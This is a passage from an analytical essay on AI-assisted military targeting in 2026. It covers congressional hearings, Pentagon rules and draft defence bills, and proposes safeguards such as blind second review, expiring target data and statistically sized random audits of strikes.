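Speed need not have this effect, because staff could use the time that software saves to check targets more carefully. In a US Army exercise in late 2020, identifying a target and passing it digitally to a missile unit took more than 12 hours. The time has since fallen to under a minute, according to Republic World's *US Army’s Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System*. An army could add an hour of review and still be faster than before. But Noah Sylvia, an analyst quoted in RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), said the faster tempo had put commanders under "greater pressure to create targets more quickly". If so, commanders were using the saved time to find more targets.

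The second objection is about scale. When each target takes less work, commanders can afford to attack more of them, and the number of wrongful strikes depends on both the error rate and the total:

wrongful strikes = number of strikes × share that are wrong

If 10 per cent of 100 strikes are wrong, 10 strikes are wrongful. If software halves the error rate but commanders carry out 1,000 strikes, 50 are wrongful. To keep the number at 10, the software would have to cut the error rate to 1 per cent. Albergotti similarly noted that autonomous weapons could prove safer overall and still make deadly errors at scale.

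This arithmetic leaves out what the extra strikes achieve. Some might destroy missiles that would have killed people, or replace a ground assault that would have killed more. AI's share of the increase is also uncertain. The monitoring group Airwars called the pace of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, 17,000 targets in 40 days, "near unprecedented in modern conflict". Just Security, which cites that figure, accepts that nobody can definitively attribute the pace to AI.

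### The September 2026 hearing

Congress heard these objections on 16 September 2026. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported the witnesses' warning that human approval may not be enough to control decisions made with AI. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, names five witnesses, who came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre. None was a serving official or software supplier, so the people who use and sell these systems were not there to answer.

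Before the hearing, Human Rights Watch had already warned in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that protection for civilians could erode as states accept less human judgement and treat "probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment". Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also warns that harm to civilians can come to seem normal once armed forces use such systems habitually. Both are predictions about institutions rather than measured effects, though they fit the case of the officer in Gaza who spent 20 seconds on each name well.

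The witnesses' point was that a person can make the final decision and still have too little time or information to make it well. The Pentagon's usual reply does not address this. Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones, CNN reported. Congress also can't easily check his statement. Asked whether a person always approves strikes, Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said, "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it," according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

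### What better models would and would not fix

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story about an invented strike, contains both kinds of problem. Software translates a text message from a regional dialect that the analyst can't read. It then rates how likely the sender is to belong to the enemy army, and gives him seven out of ten, partly because of his friends and phone calls. The analyst has three minutes to check the evidence.

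A better model might translate the dialect correctly. It should also recognise vehicles more reliably in snow or unfamiliar terrain, and detect when a playground has been added to a warehouse. It may be harder to trick, too. Crootof describes a test in which eight US Marines fooled software trained to recognise them. They somersaulted, hid under a cardboard box or posed as a fir tree. A current model might well detect a Marine under a box, but fighters would look for new tricks.

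Even with an excellent model, the analyst would have only three minutes, and a man's friendships would still not make him a soldier. A model also can't detect hostages whose captors never let them outside. If its developers count rescue workers as members of an armed group, a more accurate model will label rescue workers as members more reliably.

Missing ground truth limits any model that learns from past decisions. Suppose a model agrees with the military's recorded labels in 98 per cent of cases, but 10 per cent of those labels are wrong. The model's real accuracy is then between 88 per cent, if all the labels it disagrees with were right, and 92 per cent, if they were all wrong. Its test score of 98 per cent is too high, and training it to match the labels more closely would only bring its real accuracy nearer to 90 per cent.

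Protective tools need data about civilians, which armed forces have been slow to collect. Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI*, by a former member of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, calls this a "civilian data deficit". The article puts the Pentagon's AI budget for 2026 at more than $13 billion and finds no programme dedicated to using AI to protect civilians. It overlooks the AI assistant that the Center built in 2025 to validate information about civilians, but one tool from an office of nine people is very little compared with that budget.

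### The rules in 2026

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* notes that such flexible wording, which several Western armed forces use, doesn't require strict human control over every action. The House of Representatives' draft of the annual defence bill would extend the Pentagon's policy to AI that supports or recommends decisions about force, including target development. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called this a "big change", which suggests that the current directive doesn't clearly cover systems like Maven.

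American law is even less specific. CNN found that it makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they can use AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in its June 2026 *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* that federal law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from attacking a person without real human control. Directives are also easy to change. One expert told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise them without Congress.

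Several senators proposed firmer rules in 2026, and the Senate's draft of the defence bill adopted some of them. It would require tests in realistic conditions, training for operators in how to question or override the software, and a central record of failures. The House's draft includes a programme for reporting AI incidents. The text was still before Congress on 8 December 2026 as the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), and negotiators could change all of these provisions before it becomes law. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) still listed questions for members to ask the Pentagon about its use of AI in targeting and its protections for civilians.

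International talks are at an earlier stage. The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI in December 2024, and the Red Cross sent the Secretary-General its views in April 2025. Human Rights Watch described UN discussions in June 2026 as a chance for states to clarify how existing law applies and where they need new law.

The law already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. This duty is written into Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has signed but not ratified. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* cites the Red Cross's commentary on the treaty, which ties the duty to specific targeting decisions rather than to the regulation of technology in general. But the article argues that the duty covers every stage of a decision, including when software classifies a building. On this reading,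 the law supports checking each target more than it supports requiring tests of a whole system.

### Six safeguards

The table matches six safeguards with the failures they address and the closest existing rule or proposal.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Closest rule or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive value at the real base rate | A good test score that conceals a poor target list | Slotkin bill: error rate no higher than a trained operator's |
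| Independent test labels | Testing a model against the beliefs that shaped it | Senate draft: tests in realistic conditions |
| Second reviewer who does not see the first verdict | Reviewers repeating each other's mistakes | July 2026 bill: check AI targets against a non-AI source |
| Data with expiry dates | Old records that nobody has checked | Legal duty to verify targets, with no fixed interval |
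| Random audits of outcomes | Mistakes that nobody reports | Both drafts: records of AI incidents |
| Power to halt use | Known errors that lead to no change | Senate draft: ability to intervene in or stop an attack |

A supplier might test its software on 500 fighters and 500 other people. If the software misses 10 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, it will flag 450 fighters and 25 other people, which is a predictive value of 95 per cent. In the invented valley where one person in 50 was a militant, the same error rates gave a predictive value of 27 per cent. A buyer therefore needs the predictive value at the base rate of the place where the software will operate, or a range of values if nobody knows the base rate.

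Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would let the defence secretary waive a ban on autonomous killing only in extraordinary circumstances, and only if the system's error rate was no higher than a trained operator's. That test is sensible for software that replaces one operator but too weak for software that searches a population, because a system as accurate as an analyst will wrongly flag 100 times as many people if it screens 100 times as many.

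The people who supply the correct answers for a test must not rely on the intelligence that went into the model. The NSA's check against phones already under surveillance did not meet this condition, and the Israeli army's check of Lavender's list probably didn't either. A good test also needs difficult cases, such as police officers, militants' brothers and farmers with rifles. Senator Adam Schiff's bill comes closest to requiring such tests, since it calls for a realistic civilian presence in testing and for studies of how people and machines work together. Just Security found that the broader testing provisions in other bills did not necessarily specify the benchmarks or who should do the testing.

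Hiding the first verdict is probably the easiest of the six to adopt. Software could withhold its score until an analyst has recorded his own judgement. In the earlier example, a second reviewer who shared the first one's blind spots let 16 of the 20 remaining wrongful strikes go ahead. If hiding the first verdict reduced his misses from 80 to 50 per cent, 10 would go ahead. To do much better, he would also need different evidence, because two people can independently misread the same blurred video.

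A bipartisan bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. The idea is good, but the outdated database entry for the Minab school did not come from AI, so a commander could satisfy the rule by consulting that same entry. To prevent this, the rule would also have to require a source independent of the software's data. Völkerrechtsblog notes that journalists identified the school from open sources alone, so an independent check was possible.

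Expiry dates would deal with outdated records more directly. If 2 per cent of the buildings on a list of 1,000 targets change their use each year, about 183 entries will be wrong after ten years without checks. If staff check every entry once a year, no more than about 20 will be wrong at any time. The software should not recommend a target whose entry has expired, even with a warning, because people can ignore warnings, as senior officials reportedly did before the Minab strike.

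### How large an audit has to be

Auditing a random sample of completed strikes, instead of waiting for complaints, would avoid the problem of selective labels. Investigators outside the chain of command would establish what each target had really been.

Suppose they examine 300 strikes and find no mistakes. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, each strike would have a 99 per cent chance of being correct, and the chance that all 300 were correct would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. The auditors can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. The exact minimum is 299 cases, and a simple rule gives nearly the same answer:

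cases needed with no error ≈ 3 ÷ error rate to be ruled out

| Error rate to be ruled out | Cases needed with no error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For a large campaign, the sample size needed hardly depends on the total number of strikes. Hudson, writing in Foreign Policy in Focus, puts the number of US strikes in Iran at 13,500, so a sample of 300 would be about 2 per cent of them. Azmat Khan and one colleague investigated 103 airstrikes in Iraq, so a government could investigate 300 where it had access.

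An audit that allows no errors can fail a system that meets the standard. A system with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 300 cases without a mistake. Auditors can allow for this by deciding in advance to tolerate one error, but they then need 473 cases to support the same conclusion. They can't keep adding cases after finding an error until the result looks acceptable.

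Missing cases are a bigger problem than a small sample. If investigators can't reach 30 of the 300 sites, and those strikes were all mistakes, the error rate in the sample is at least 10 per cent. The auditors would have to report that possibility. Leaving the 30 cases out would repeat what the military in effect did when it labelled reports it could not check "noncredible".

An overall error rate can also hide a higher rate for one kind of strike. Suppose 5 per cent of strikes are on unidentified people, and one in ten of those is a mistake. A random sample of 300 strikes would include about 15 on unidentified people, and there is a 21 per cent chance that none of the 15 would be a mistake. Auditors would therefore need a separate sample for each kind of strike. To estimate the false alarm rate as well, they would also have to investigate people who were not attacked.

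The records an audit would need may not exist. Airwars asked US Central Command whether AI had caused an error in a strike on 2 February 2024. A spokesman first replied that there was "no indication that AI was used", then that the command could not determine whether it had been. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian casualty assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target. Without such records, disputes about blame can last for decades. The West Point researchers write that the *Vincennes*' combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner and that the crew overrode it, while Crootof writes that the system mislabelled the airliner as a fighter jet.

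The incident records that Congress proposed would help, but they can only include failures that somebody notices. Just Security also found that few of the proposals specifically require reports of civilian harm or of people relying too much on software.

### When to stop

An audit is of little use if nobody acts on it. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a good precedent from Afghanistan, where CNA analysts tracked the share of operations that harmed civilians each month. In January 2011 the analysts saw that share rising for several types of operation and told the international force's headquarters. The headquarters quickly changed its practices, and the rates came back down.

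That correction depended on a commander who wanted to hear bad news, and a fixed rule would reduce that dependence. Hudson compares military AI with commercial software, where engineers sometimes agree on a limit for failures, called an "error budget", and stop releasing new versions once they exceed it. He finds no equally clear public rule that slows down a targeting system after it has contributed to serious harm.

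Such a rule could be simple. Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is 1 per cent, auditors investigate 100 random strikes a month, and use of the software stops if they find four or more mistakes. If the true error rate were exactly 1 per cent, chance would trigger the rule in about one month in 54, whereas an error rate of 5 per cent would trigger it in about three months in four. Because an investigation can take longer than a short war, the rule could still stop the software too late.

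The Senate's draft would let operators intervene in or end a particular attack. An operator who sees a child on the screen needs that power, but he can't see that a system has been wrong in 5 per cent of cases across a campaign. The authority to suspend the system would have to belong to someone who sees the audits and is not responsible for keeping up the pace of strikes.

Safeguards need testing too. Commanders in Afghanistan stopped troops from firing warning shots after some shots harmed civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski report that this increased civilian harm overall, because it took away one of the few ways troops had to warn approaching drivers.

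### Comparison with medicine and banking

Lewis and Ilachinski cite medical imaging and bank fraud detection as fields where AI already works well. Much of the experience in those fields should carry over to targeting. A radiologist looking for a rare cancer faces the same base-rate problem as an analyst looking for a militant, and may also accept a wrong suggestion or overlook something the software failed to mark. Crootof recommends learning from high-risk industries how to design the whole decision process, including the operator's screen. She points to the 2017 accident on the warship *John S. McCain*, in which a confusing navigation interface contributed to the deaths of ten American sailors.

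The comparison is weaker for finding and correcting mistakes. A doctor who sees a suspicious shadow can order a biopsy before operating, and the result gives the software's developers a reliable label. If a bank wrongly blocks a card, the customer complains and the bank restores it. A wrongful strike can kill the person who would have complained and destroy the evidence of his identity.

Banks also lose customers when they make too many mistakes. Crootof writes that military contractors are protected from product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects in their products. A supplier that wants another contract still has a reason to make reliable software, but its customer, the military, may not know about many of the mistakes.
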